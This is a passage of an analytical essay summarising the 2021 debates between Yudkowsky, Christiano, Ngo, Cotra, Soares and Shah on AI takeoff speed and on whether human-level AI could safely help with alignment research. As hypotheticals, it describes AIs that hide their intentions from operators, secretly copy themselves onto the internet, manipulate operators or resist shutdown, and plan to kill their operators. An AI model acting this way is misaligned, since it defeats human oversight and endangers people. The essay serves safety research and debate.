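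The business examples are weaker than the physical ones. People want the currency and the shop that other people already use, so a product with slightly worse technology can end up with a far smaller share of the market. But an AI that did research nearly as well as the best one would still be useful to whoever had it. Christiano also listed many technologies whose progress was smooth, including early computers, cars, trains, solar panels and genome sequencing. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industries that have them.

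He gave several reasons why an AI that was nearly good enough might achieve little. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go, so having most of the parts does not guarantee most of the performance. Some situations also reward only complete success. An AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would expect to get caught and so do nothing suspicious, while one that was very sure of hiding everything would act.

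He also sketched how self-improvement might carry a system past the useful stage. In his scenario, DeepMind uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then sets the next version to work on itself. The staff are excited by the result and give the system ten times the computing power. It becomes generally intelligent, notices that there are people it should hide from, and secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility. He meant it as a counterexample in which a precursor had 95 percent of the code but far less than 95 percent of the effect.

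Even a precursor that clearly showed the danger might not help. Yudkowsky expected a weaker AI to avoid some of the behavior its operators would object to before any AI understood enough to avoid all of it, and he expected the operators to be pleased with how well the weaker one behaved. If they recognized the problem and stopped, he thought they would fail to align the system and somebody else would go ahead.

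Christiano replied that whatever the world-ending system did, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, somewhat more slowly. He had no strong view about precursors "containing 90% of the technology". The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are about shared ideas, so they don't address his claim. The Flyer and the pile are relevant to it, since no earlier machine did the same thing less well.

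As a closer analogy, Yudkowsky suggested an AI system that starts working only after someone tells its builders about a technique such as batch normalization, which makes deep networks easier to train. Christiano thought this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects" but not at the leading edge, where people have already found the easy improvements.

That answer depends on many leading developers already working on the approach that leads to AGI. In a follow-up on 15 September, Yudkowsky drew on the investor Peter Thiel's argument that innovators need to believe in secrets, meaning things that can be known but that few people know yet. He thought "Takeoff Speeds" described a world without secrets, in which nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He found such a world conceivable, and expected everyone to die in it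 too, but he did not accept it as the default.

Yudkowsky's example from that week was the stock market. Prices had swung sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for several weeks. If even heavily traded markets react late and suddenly to public news, he asked, why should investment in AI come early and smoothly? Christiano noted that the overall market had fallen 1.5 percent since Friday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that 2 percent was roughly noise and that he had meant the wider price swings closer to Evergrande.

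### The nuclear pile

Christiano had also written that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not progress so gradually. He pointed out that a nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001. The factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation of a chain reaction, so the reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

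If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, about 0.00005 of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times the size of the last, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2 percent difference in the factor thus makes the final number nearly 500 million times larger. A self-improving AI might behave similarly. If each improvement leads it to find slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, its progress slows to a stop unless people keep adding to it. If each leads to slightly more than one, its progress continues without their help.

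This shows that a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in behavior, but not how fast growth would be afterward. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That would be under twelve minutes if a generation lasted a second, and nearly 58 years if it lasted a month. The analogy also assumes that the factor stays above 1 as the easy improvements run out.

A pile just below the threshold can also be useful. If a steady source feeds neutrons into it, the pile doubles what the source supplies at a factor of 0.5, multiplies it by ten at 0.9, and by a hundred at 0.99. If human researchers are the source, an AI with a factor of 0.5 would already double the pace of AI research, which is the milestone Christiano kept asking about. Whether anyone could use such a system depends on how long AI takes to get from 0.5 to 1, which we can't infer from nuclear physics. At Chicago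 the last step took an hour because the builders were adding to a pile whose design they already understood.

In his November messages, Yudkowsky explained why he expected the passage to be short. He was drafting a story about how the world might end, in which Google Brain published a technique that made the training of very large networks about ten times faster. He then revised the story so that the technique looks like an improvement of only 20 percent, but somebody can adapt it to make a different project work for the first time, one in which an AI keeps learning as it runs. He thought disaster was much more likely to follow when something went from impossible to possible but expensive than when a known method became ten times cheaper. Such a change need not show up beforehand on any graph of existing tasks.

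### The argument from human evolution

His main evidence that intelligence has such a threshold was the human species. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection cannot have trained humans one at a time in physics, chemistry, metallurgy and the many other subjects needed to build a nuclear plant, because none of our ancestors practised them. It selected humans for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could also handle the rest. Natural selection also works by adding genes, and it had time to add only a fairly small number. So, he reasoned, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a huge number of subjects at once. He concluded that AI researchers could come across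 a similar change, which would supply what he called the core of generality.

He thought that AI could exploit such a change much faster than humans had. The owner of a working artificial brain can buy a hundred times as many processors, whereas people cannot enlarge their brains a hundredfold. Through culture, humans had gone from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI in the last 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards. At the pace of AI development, he said, the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement would be a month, or possibly an hour.

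The translation from evolutionary time to research time is the weakest part, because the result depends on what one measures. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated roughly six million years ago. If that whole period corresponds to ten years of AI research, the last 10,000 years correspond to six days. But Christiano thought that natural selection was already "going crazy with the brains" millions of years ago, and that humans were doing the same with culture hundreds of thousands of years ago. On the same scale, two million years correspond to more than three years of research, and 300,000 years to six months. Somebody who counts early humans as equivalent to useful AI therefore gets a passage that lasts years.

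### The replies from Christiano and Cotra

Christiano first replied in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas AI designers would be. Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this reply into two claims: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to accumulate culture all along, and that people will keep selecting for whatever makes their AIs more capable. One reader of the essay thought simple changes had probably made a great difference to human ancestors, and that the real question was whether AI researchers would go as long as evolution had without finding such changes.

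Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because it assumed progress would be smooth. He accepted that evolution differs from AI research. He even accepted that gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, had produced broad but shallow abilities that no animal had. But he did not think either point made it unlikely that somebody would find deeper abilities before the shallow ones had transformed the economy.

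On 21 September Cotra asked how much of this depended on the difference between chimpanzees and humans being something other than brain size, and Yudkowsky's answer showed that a lot of it did. He said intelligence would be less dangerous by default in a world where evolution had simply added more of the same brain and got predictably more intelligence. He did not believe this had happened, because brains should then have grown much earlier. Cotra had looked for a calculation of how quickly they should have grown in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", but had found only qualitative statements, and he had no calculation to give her. She thought it very plausible that general intelligence had not benefited most animals much, so that selection for it was weak and bigger brains took a few million years to evolve.

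Yudkowsky answered by pointing to elephants and dinosaurs. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones. Cotra and Christiano replied that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In that case, Yudkowsky said, elephants should have been able to add some easily, since they already had large heads, which in humans make childbirth dangerous. Large dinosaurs should have become intelligent even earlier, because a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. As neither happened, he concluded that hominids must have had better neural algorithms, which made each additional synapse more useful.

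Christiano thought this proved too much. Birds are clearly intelligent even though their brains are small and use little energy, so such brains are possible, but evolution did not give them to mammals. We therefore can't safely infer that evolution would have done something merely because it was possible. Elephants need big brains mostly to operate big bodies. He also thought that brain size had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, which would put any threshold well before the split between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals, and he found it an odd coincidence that the decisive change should have come just after them. He thought primates had beaten birds "by a hair" and expected that elephants would also have become intelligent given enough time, perhaps within 100 million years.

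Yudkowsky said that if algorithms mattered most, one would expect faster growth in the cleverer animals. Christiano agreed, so long as chimpanzees and birds already had the good algorithms. Cotra then made what seems the most important point in the exchange, that Yudkowsky had argued for a major innovation between dinosaurs and humans but not yet for one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky answered only that his model did not require one there in the same way. A few minutes earlier, he had told Christiano that 95 percent of the improvements should already have been present in the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans. He also expected, less strongly, that there had been many genetic changes to brain circuitry since then.

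The comparison with chimpanzees was meant to show that a small last step can have enormous effects. The argument is considerably weaker if most of the relevant improvements built up earlier, over tens of millions of years, because the human case then looks more like a long accumulation followed by rapid cultural growth.

Christiano extrapolated from the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans, and estimated that a person with a brain as small as a chimpanzee's would be about four standard deviations below average, with an IQ of 40. That seemed to him roughly right for a chimpanzee, allowing for some adaptation to culture. Yudkowsky thought it blatantly false. He objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, so they are a poor guide to what a healthy smaller brain could do. His objection is fair, and an extrapolation that far beyond the normal range would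 be fragile in any case.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried counting innovations. Christiano would accept that one difference between humans and their smaller-brained ancestors was as large as the transformer's advantage over the networks it replaced, if Yudkowsky accepted about ten such differences further back. Yudkowsky asked whether he would accept 27 recent differences and 243 earlier ones. Christiano agreed at first, then said that 27 was not plausible. By then Yudkowsky was "again feeling confused about cruxes".

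### Cheetahs and robots

They returned to evolution on 4 November and located their disagreement more exactly. Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a substance, G, that is of little use until an animal has a great deal of it. As late as 1,000 years ago, cheetahs could outrun any human. An investor in fast animals would have put money into muscles and tendons, with no reason to copy humans until very late. He thought people might likewise invest in profitable robots and neglect the research that led to AGI, because its early products would not be very profitable.

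Christiano accepted most of the analogy. He imagined a series of AGIs, each better than the last, to match the series of human ancestors. The final one takes over the world and might build better robots along the way. But he pointed out that this story covers only when an AGI becomes a better robot. The important question was when AGIs start to replace the people who design robots, and whether that happens one hour or two years before the takeover. Evolution has no parallel to this, because early humans did not help natural selection design better humans.

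This seems right and is the main limit on the whole argument. A half-intelligent AI can write code for its developers, whereas a half-intelligent hominid contributed nothing to the process improving hominid brains. Yudkowsky responded that replacing people at designing robots sounded to him as though "the world is about to end or has already ended". This restates his expectation that the ability comes late, which the cheetah example does not support.

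Christiano also conceded that if human brains were not much better than other animals' brains at controlling a body, the world would clearly be more like Yudkowsky's picture in that respect, though this alone would not persuade him of a fast takeoff. But he expected that a human brain adapted to run an elephant's body would beat a real elephant without using tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux. Neither had changed his mind when Yudkowsky had to leave for a call.

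Later writers were harsher about the analogy. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attacked the related argument that human minds, once evolved, gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and that AI will likewise outpace its training. Readers also objected that genes can pass on very little of what an animal has learned. Culture got around that limit, but language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start and have no obvious equivalent limit. The history of hominids shows that a large jump in ability is possible, but it gives little help in estimating how many months one would take in a laboratory.

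### How short Yudkowsky expected the passage to be

Yudkowsky's remarks about duration refer to several intervals. He wrote on 14 September that he expected growth of 5 percent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds are the length of the final attack, after an AI has become far more capable than people, not the time it spends near their level.

Yudkowsky was much less definite about the length of that time. The range of two hours to a couple of years was Cotra's recollection of things he had said earlier, and he did not dispute it. She asked him and Christiano how they would spread their probability over the range, and guessed that Yudkowsky's answer was "who knows". He gave no figures. Shortly afterwards he said he could imagine, without insisting on it, an odd interval of two years or three months in which "strange half-genius systems" were around. When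 Christiano asked whether he simply had a very broad distribution, in which many of the possible values were less than a month, he replied "not exactly?" and did not offer a different distribution.

He also said that humans became able to build better machines than evolution had at almost the same moment they became able to take over the world. An AI that followed the same course might have only an hour between the two, though he added that this was not his median estimate. In November he imagined an early phase that would go "maybe slowly-by-my-standards", in which people still had to push the AI along, before its gains started to build on each other. He was surer about what would happen once an AI was well above human ability than about the turbulent period before that.

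He thought AI could cross the human range in hours, but he did not predict that it would. He did predict that people would not spend ten years at an intermediate level while companies perfected the technology and sold it widely, and on 5 September he had guessed that the roughly human phase would last less than five years. A two-year phase could fit both his view and Christiano's. MIRI's later summary of his position, that AI would "very quickly progress" to being able to save or destroy the world, leaves out most of this uncertainty. Years afterwards, readers were still arguing about how fast he had meant.

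Soares had described Yudkowsky as confident that humanity would not pass slowly through a "half-capable" window. Yudkowsky did not fully accept this description. He said a slow passage could happen, and that he would have no right to complain if it did.

Yudkowsky expected little help from half-capable systems because he thought dangerous systems would be the first to gain the abilities that mattered. His example was making two strawberries identical down to their cells, which would require inventing a new field of engineering. He thought the first system to manage it would be a dangerous, "laserlike" one that plans effectively towards a goal. Even if a safer design could do the same, he thought it would arrive after the world had ended. Soares inferred that Ngo pictured governments facing AGI after a few warning shots and a century's worth of progress in ten years, while Yudkowsky pictured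 them facing it "the day after tomorrow", with nothing more alarming beforehand than chatbots that sounded human.

### Regulation and the quiet economy

Yudkowsky expected the economy to look ordinary until close to the end, partly because of law and habit. He said companies could already design a vaccine in a day but needed years to get permission to sell it, and builders knew how to make cheap houses but were not allowed to build them. A slightly cleverer AI would meet the same obstacles. He thought the existing economy rewarded only "amounts of cleverness large enough to bypass bureaucratic structures", as Bitcoin had done when earlier digital currencies were illegal. In one of his scenarios, AI lowered world output by 5 percent by automatically filing lawsuits and environmental objections.

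The other part of his explanation was that AI systems' abilities were incomplete. A car that drives itself well in 99 percent of situations is economically almost worthless on ordinary roads. It could be very valuable in a new city with fenced streets and no human drivers, but nobody was building such cities. He thought GPT-3 similarly had few uses because it was not quite right and not quite complete.

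Christiano answered that nobody expected houses and medicine to lead an AI boom. He expected AI to go mostly into improving hardware and software, and into factories, robots, solar panels and mining equipment. He thought some governments might forbid these things, but that it was unlikely all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejected open borders, and that regulators everywhere made the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision". Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share work among its own chips, and nobody had needed to approve it. Yudkowsky thought this use would soon reach its limit, but he agreed that AI used throughout the chipmaking process, with no other bottlenecks, would be a much bigger part of a foom than he usually imagined.

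Ngo found the argument from bureaucracy unconvincing, because the barriers did not seem severe enough to cause a fast takeoff. The argument also does not establish that the passage will be short, because regulators can keep an AI from building houses without keeping a laboratory from using it for research. If regulation is what keeps AI from changing the economy, the lack of economic change is weak evidence of how long alignment researchers have had access to capable systems.

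This helps explain why Yudkowsky had so few early forecasts to offer. Christiano said the main thing he learned from the first evening was that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable model, even if someone could do so with a model that ended the world. Income was the easiest measure of whether an AI mattered, so this ruled out most of the bets they might have made.

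### The track-record objection

Yudkowsky had written that people who found "Takeoff Speeds" persuasive were the sort who got "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano objected strongly. He said that nobody could claim events had surprised the other side without having made a different prediction. He offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries and the value of language models, and let Yudkowsky choose the topic.

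Yudkowsky mostly declined to make predictions. "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days", he said, and later, "I don't think I know numbers." Cotra was puzzled that someone so confident about the end had nothing unusual to say about the years before 2030. Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. In September he said that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars, but in November he softened this to a very tentative guess.

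He had a reasonable explanation for his reluctance. Both men would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, so they would usually give the same answer. He expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which, and in 2015 he could not have named Go as one of them. A bet on his most distinctive prediction could not pay out, because nobody would be alive to collect if it came true. He also distrusted explanations after the fact, because someone can always find a curve that fits whatever happened.

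Yudkowsky used the roboticist Hans Moravec as an example of what trends miss. In a 1988 book, Moravec had correctly projected the growth of computing power, and Yudkowsky remembered him predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Christiano remembered 2030. When they looked up the passage, it gave two dates, both from the same curve, for enough computing power to run a humanlike machine: before 2010 on a $10 million supercomputer, and 2030 on a $1,000 personal computer. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how easily people reinterpret a trend once they know the outcome, while Christiano thought that 2030 would still make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time.

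None of this answers Christiano's objection. If the two views predict the same things until the end, nothing that happens before then, including AlphaGo, is evidence for one over the other. If Yudkowsky's view makes surprises more likely, it should be possible to count them. The objection does not show that a fast takeoff is unlikely, since a view can be true and still hard to test in advance. Yudkowsky fairly complained in return that Christiano should not claim to have been unsurprised by GPT-3 unless he had said beforehand that he expected it.

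In comments under the published log, Christiano described how the counting might work. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five independent surprising events a 20 percent chance and Christiano gives each 5 percent. If none happens, that outcome is about 2.4 times as likely on Christiano's view. If exactly one happens, that outcome is about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's.

They had already had a small test of this kind. On 3 November Yudkowsky posted a paper on EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. The more efficient version of DeepMind's MuZero, which replayed past frames, had used 200 million, though it played better. He suggested that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. Karnofsky later pointed out that the frame counts were consistent with an improvement of up to 2,000 times. But the pseudonymous writer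 Gwern estimated that this version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match it. Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so he did not find another fourfold gain shocking. He also doubted that DeepMind had been trying hard to reduce the number of frames needed.

DeepMind published similar work almost immediately, and a friend there told Barnes that researchers had tried the key idea earlier, before they were focused on learning from little data, and had dropped it. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and did not count against Christiano's view. "I broadly agree; you win a Bayes point", he wrote on 26 November, though both men noted that the size of the gain was still uncertain. He added that even jerky progress looks slow nearly all the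 time. If he was right, Christiano would win small points in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more points once every year or two.

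## The dispute over whether human-level AI could do alignment research

Years of human-level AI would help with alignment only if that AI could do useful research and people could rely on the results. In his logged discussion with Yudkowsky on 5 September, Ngo suggested using AI to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky replied that this would need extreme levels of alignment to begin with, and that anyone who could do it should do something easier first.

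### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky meant "something easier" to be another pivotal act, an action powerful enough to stop anyone from later destroying the world with AI. He thought that once AGI existed and could be made dangerously superhuman, only a few groups would have it for at best three months to two years, and one of them would have to use that time to remove the danger from all the others. His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. He did not plan to do this. The example stood in for an act he did not name, for which he thought an AI would be easier to align but which was just as far outside what was politically acceptable.

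This requirement rules out most of what a human-level AI might do. Whenever somebody proposed a modest use of AI, Yudkowsky asked why people weren't already doing it. He argued that anything people could do was evidently not enough to save the world, and that doing what they couldn't would take an AI well beyond them. On 8 September he said the only thing he could think of that somebody barely smarter than a human could do to end the danger was to build a friendly AI. He had tried to set up a group of people to do that. Giving the job to an AI seemed to him a chicken-and-egg problem, because an AI that could do it safely would already be aligned.

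This reasoning does not account for the number of researchers. The owner of one AI as good as a skilled researcher can run thousands of copies of it, but in 2021 there were not thousands of skilled alignment researchers to hire. AIs no smarter than human researchers might therefore finish work that people could do in principle, but not in time.

Ngo thought the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", but he agreed to argue within it and offered two more candidates. AI might monitor AGI projects so well that the United States and China could work on one together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might help produce demonstrations of the danger compelling enough for world leaders to slow everything down. Yudkowsky thought countries would never accept enough monitoring, and that an AI able to persuade leaders would be a superhuman manipulator, about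 the worst kind of AI to have to align. Ngo suspected that they also disagreed about geopolitics, but he preferred to discuss how minds work.

### Ngo's case

In his document of 25 September, which he and Yudkowsky then discussed in marginal comments, Ngo wrote that the systems that had met AI's "grand challenges" were narrow. People had once thought of chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it was useless for almost anything else. Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding needed more flexible learning, but the systems that succeeded at them were still nowhere near general. He expected this pattern to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

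His explanation was that evolution shaped people in harsh surroundings where it helped to gain power over others, and did very little to adapt their brains to science. So he thought it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world. People tend to assume that the two abilities belong together because humans have both. Barnes was not convinced. She thought that predicting the world and influencing it might well have more in common than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science, in which case training an AI for one would also make it much better at the other.

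Ngo expected much of the useful work to come from AI trained on bounded tasks, with the results rated by people, perhaps with help from other AIs. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system earns rewards for pursuing goals over long periods in a rich environment. He thought such training was a long way off, because feedback from the real world arrives slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to make. Yudkowsky accepted one reading of Ngo's view, but thought that any safety came from the tasks being bounded and little or none of it from the human ratings. He also doubted that the difficulty of making environments would delay anyone for long, since setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

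On 5 September Ngo had described how such a system might be trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days and become very good at finding patterns in the data. If it ran for a week or a month, it would lose track of what it was doing, because it had never been trained to remember things for that long. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible precaution, though not enough to make it safe. But he pointed out that abilities can extend beyond the training, as when Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words), turned out to work on about 4,000. A tenfold extension did not surprise Ngo, and a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little. For an AI trained on three-day experiments, a tenfold extension would mean staying coherent for a month, and a hundredfold one for most of a year.

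Yudkowsky usually considered the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein tiny compared with the range of possible minds, but he conceded that it mattered here. He thought an AGI at the village-idiot level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, provided Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. On this view, the dangerous threshold could lie inside the human range, and AI would be reasonably safe to use only during the weaker part of a human-level period.

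### Plans that work like lasers

Yudkowsky compared Ngo's hope to asking for an AI that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Such an AI is possible, but nobody would build one by accident, because the two skills are almost the same. He thought solving hard intellectual problems and taking over the world were similarly close, because both require searching through possible courses of events for one that scores well. He called a system that does this consequentialist.

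On 8 September Ngo asked why an AI could not just write plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the work itself, not from how it is done. He argued that a plan that steers the world to an unusual outcome is consequentialist whoever carries it out, and he compared a planning system without this property to "nonwet water". Ngo then distinguished an AI that works out the best plan for a hypothetical situation from one that pursues goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky thought the hypothetical planner might be noticeably safer if anyone could build it, but that someone could turn it into the dangerous kind simply by entering the real world as the hypothetical. Ngo asked whether training could at least produce an AI that spent 99 percent of its time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designed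 nanomachines and spent 1 percent of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal.

Soares thought Ngo might not have understood the argument as Yudkowsky meant it, so he restated it on 12 September. He began by observing that saving the world seems to take a long series of clever actions, since otherwise somebody could simply start. Most plans that long fail at the first unexpected obstacle, so one that works in nearly all circumstances has to include ways of noticing obstacles and getting back on course. For example, a plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time would have to cover whatever competitors might do, perhaps with superhumanly good methods for finding their weak points and putting pressure on them. Soares considered such a plan alarming even if its source had no desires.

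The parts of a working plan must also not undo each other. Soares imagined a plan that trades five oranges for two apples, then trades the two apples for four oranges, and so loses an orange. Removing all such mistakes makes the plan look as if a single consistent preference governed it. He used Yudkowsky's comparison with a laser, whose light is powerful because all the photons move in step. The mathematics behind this consistency doesn't determine what the plan aims at. A plan good enough to change history will be well aimed at some goal, but its quality is no evidence that people would choose that goal.

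Soares then extended the laser comparison to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown. To hit a small, distant target, a laser must be able to refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. In his analogy, shutting an AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goals is like putting up a mirror. People who want a corrigible AI are therefore asking for a plan that overcomes nearly every disturbance but gives way to a few particular ones, and Yudkowsky commented "GOOD ANALOGY" underneath.

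Some work supported this claim, but all of it was theoretical. MIRI once had a roomful of people spend several days trying to describe an AI that would let its operators shut it down but not steer them into doing so, and every proposal failed. In November, in Shah and Yudkowsky's log, Soares listed some ways such attempts go wrong. One design tries to talk its operators into shutting it down whenever things are going badly by its own standards. Another bets at absurd odds that nobody will shut it down. Soares said that MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict between good planning and corrigibility was only superficial, and had failed. That is evidence that the problem is hard for an idealized planner, but it leaves open how closely a real system of roughly human ability would resemble one.

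Ngo pressed this point, noting that people are the only human-level planners anyone has seen and that they deviate from the ideal in many ways, depending partly on the culture that raised them. AIs only slightly above human level might deviate as much, in directions that their training had encouraged. He thought Yudkowsky had trusted one very abstract idea too far in his earlier arguments about self-improvement and was now doing so again, a complaint the two took up at the start of their next session. Later Ngo compared consequentialism to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which seems to explain a great deal but is too loosely defined to yield firm predictions. He asked for an impressive prediction that had been derived in advance from Yudkowsky's idea. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful, when the proper question was whether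 planets move as the equations describe, though the equivalent question about AI was also open in 2021.

Yudkowsky thought a safe design was possible, and he repeatedly corrected summaries to the contrary. He thought people could even build a superintelligence that believed two plus two was five, if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He expected disaster because the easy methods would not produce safe designs, and there would be too little time to find better methods. So even on his view, a longer human-level period would help if people could use it to find those methods.

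### Theorems, proteins and nanomachinery

Yudkowsky thought some difficult work could be done without a dangerous planner. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with the idea of one designing nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build.

The reason is that the two tasks require the AI to think about different things. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to be persuaded of anything, and the AI need not know that there is a physical world. Yudkowsky thought that a wide memory for shallow patterns, combined with a deep search, might be enough to find proofs. In science, people usually have to understand and judge the results. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to design experiments, which means planning actions to learn from their results. Yudkowsky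 accepted that an AI which only analyzed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be less dangerous than an active scientist, but he couldn't see how to save the world with one.

Ngo asked what made designing nanomachinery so different from protein folding, and Yudkowsky agreed that a lot might depend on the answer. If the two were the same kind of problem, a successor to AlphaFold 2 could design the machines and be just as safe as AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky was confident that they were different, but he did not say what additional kinds of thinking nanomachinery required. In the discussion of Ngo's document, he said he would not publicly list what current systems lacked, since this might help somebody build AGI. His caution is understandable, but it left Ngo unable to check the claim that the two problems were different.

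AlphaFold is a point in Ngo's favor. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, which some people then doubted. He admitted that he could not have predicted that a system far less general than a human would do it first. He called a narrow designer of nanomachines, made of a vast number of shallow patterns, "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get", though he still did not expect it to happen.

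Yudkowsky thought alignment research was a dangerous task to give an AI, worse than nanomachinery, because it would involve writing AI code and modeling human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought of it as a particularly hard scientific problem, but Yudkowsky said it resembled one only in that it had science in it. Much of alignment research, however, consists of proving things, writing programs and running experiments on existing networks, and each of these looks closer to harmless. In November, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed whether the harmless parts would add up to anything useful.

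### Shah's proposals

On 6 November Shah sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate for his newsletter. It listed four ways of getting useful plans without dangerous goals, all of which he attributed to Ngo:

1. build narrow systems that help people save the world, for example by doing better alignment research;
2. build general systems that state plans but do not carry them out;
3. put constraints on how a consequentialist system reasons;
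4. build systems that aim at properties of the plans themselves, such as deference to a human user, and not at outcomes in the world.

Ngo accepted most of this but not the word "narrow". He meant any system that wasn't intelligent and driven enough to destroy the world, and he pointed out that humans have general intelligence without being able to destroy the world.

Yudkowsky replied most sharply on narrow systems. Shah had summarized him as saying that they were a plausible but unlikely hope, because long lists of shallow heuristics would probably not scale to doing alignment research better than people. Yudkowsky said this was not even plausible. He argued that AIs that did better alignment research than people would be "dangerous in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", however narrow their method. He also thought that having people carry out an AI's plans made no significant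 difference if the plans were strong enough to save the world. Shah understood him to think that constraints and deference were possible but tended to weaken an AI's planning, so the first AGI would probably lack them.

Shah agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning and that this is frightening. He thought each of the four approaches raised the level of intelligence at which the unsolved problem becomes fatal, though he did not claim that they solved it. For example, a harmful plan that people have to carry out must be complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads. He thought there was a fair chance that such measures would hold until AI was strong enough for a pivotal act. Temporary measures fit the idea of a human-level period better than the search for a permanent solution does, since they only have to last until something better is ready.

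Yudkowsky suspected that optimists stayed abstract so they could imagine a powerful AI when asked about usefulness and a weak one when asked about safety. He asked Shah what a safely narrow AI would do for alignment research. Shah said it might inspect a neural network and give its internal parts names that people could understand, or rewrite the network as a readable computer program. It might also look for inputs that made another AI behave badly, which researchers could use for training or testing. He thought these tasks required a good knowledge of how a network's activity relates to human concepts, but not much general planning ability. He also mentioned help with literature reviews and writing papers, but doubted that Yudkowsky was asking about this.

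Yudkowsky replied that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them. He had thought of many ideas like Shah's examples, and guessed that testing 60 of them might yield three that worked. But he expected better inspection tools to provide only "stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us", not a way to change those systems. Shah pointed out that searching for bad inputs does provide a way, because researchers can train on the inputs they find. Yudkowsky then distinguished three things people might mean by AI helping with alignment. The first was handing over a textbook from the future, which he thought would be powerful and deadly. The second was helping with literature reviews, which he thought would be safe and useless. The third was helping people translate the insides of neural networks, which he said had always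 been the plan and would not be enough. Shah said he definitely meant the third, and they agreed that their disagreement lay elsewhere.

Shah had understood Yudkowsky to mean that any plan strong enough to matter was dangerous regardless of who wrote it. The next day, he asked whether an enhanced human could write a plan to help an alien civilization while still accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares said that he would be able to help the aliens but not motivated to. On this account, the danger came from the planner's motives. Soares agreed that if somebody had a powerful planner that only ever produced correctable plans for the goal it was given, most of the problem would be solved. He said that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit". The laser analogy explains why a badly aimed planner would resist correction, but not how likely a planner is to be badly aimed.

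### Three separate objections

The logs contain three objections to relying on AI for alignment research: weak AI cannot do the research, strong AI cannot be trusted to do it, and people cannot tell good alignment research from bad. The participants often switched between these objections without saying so.

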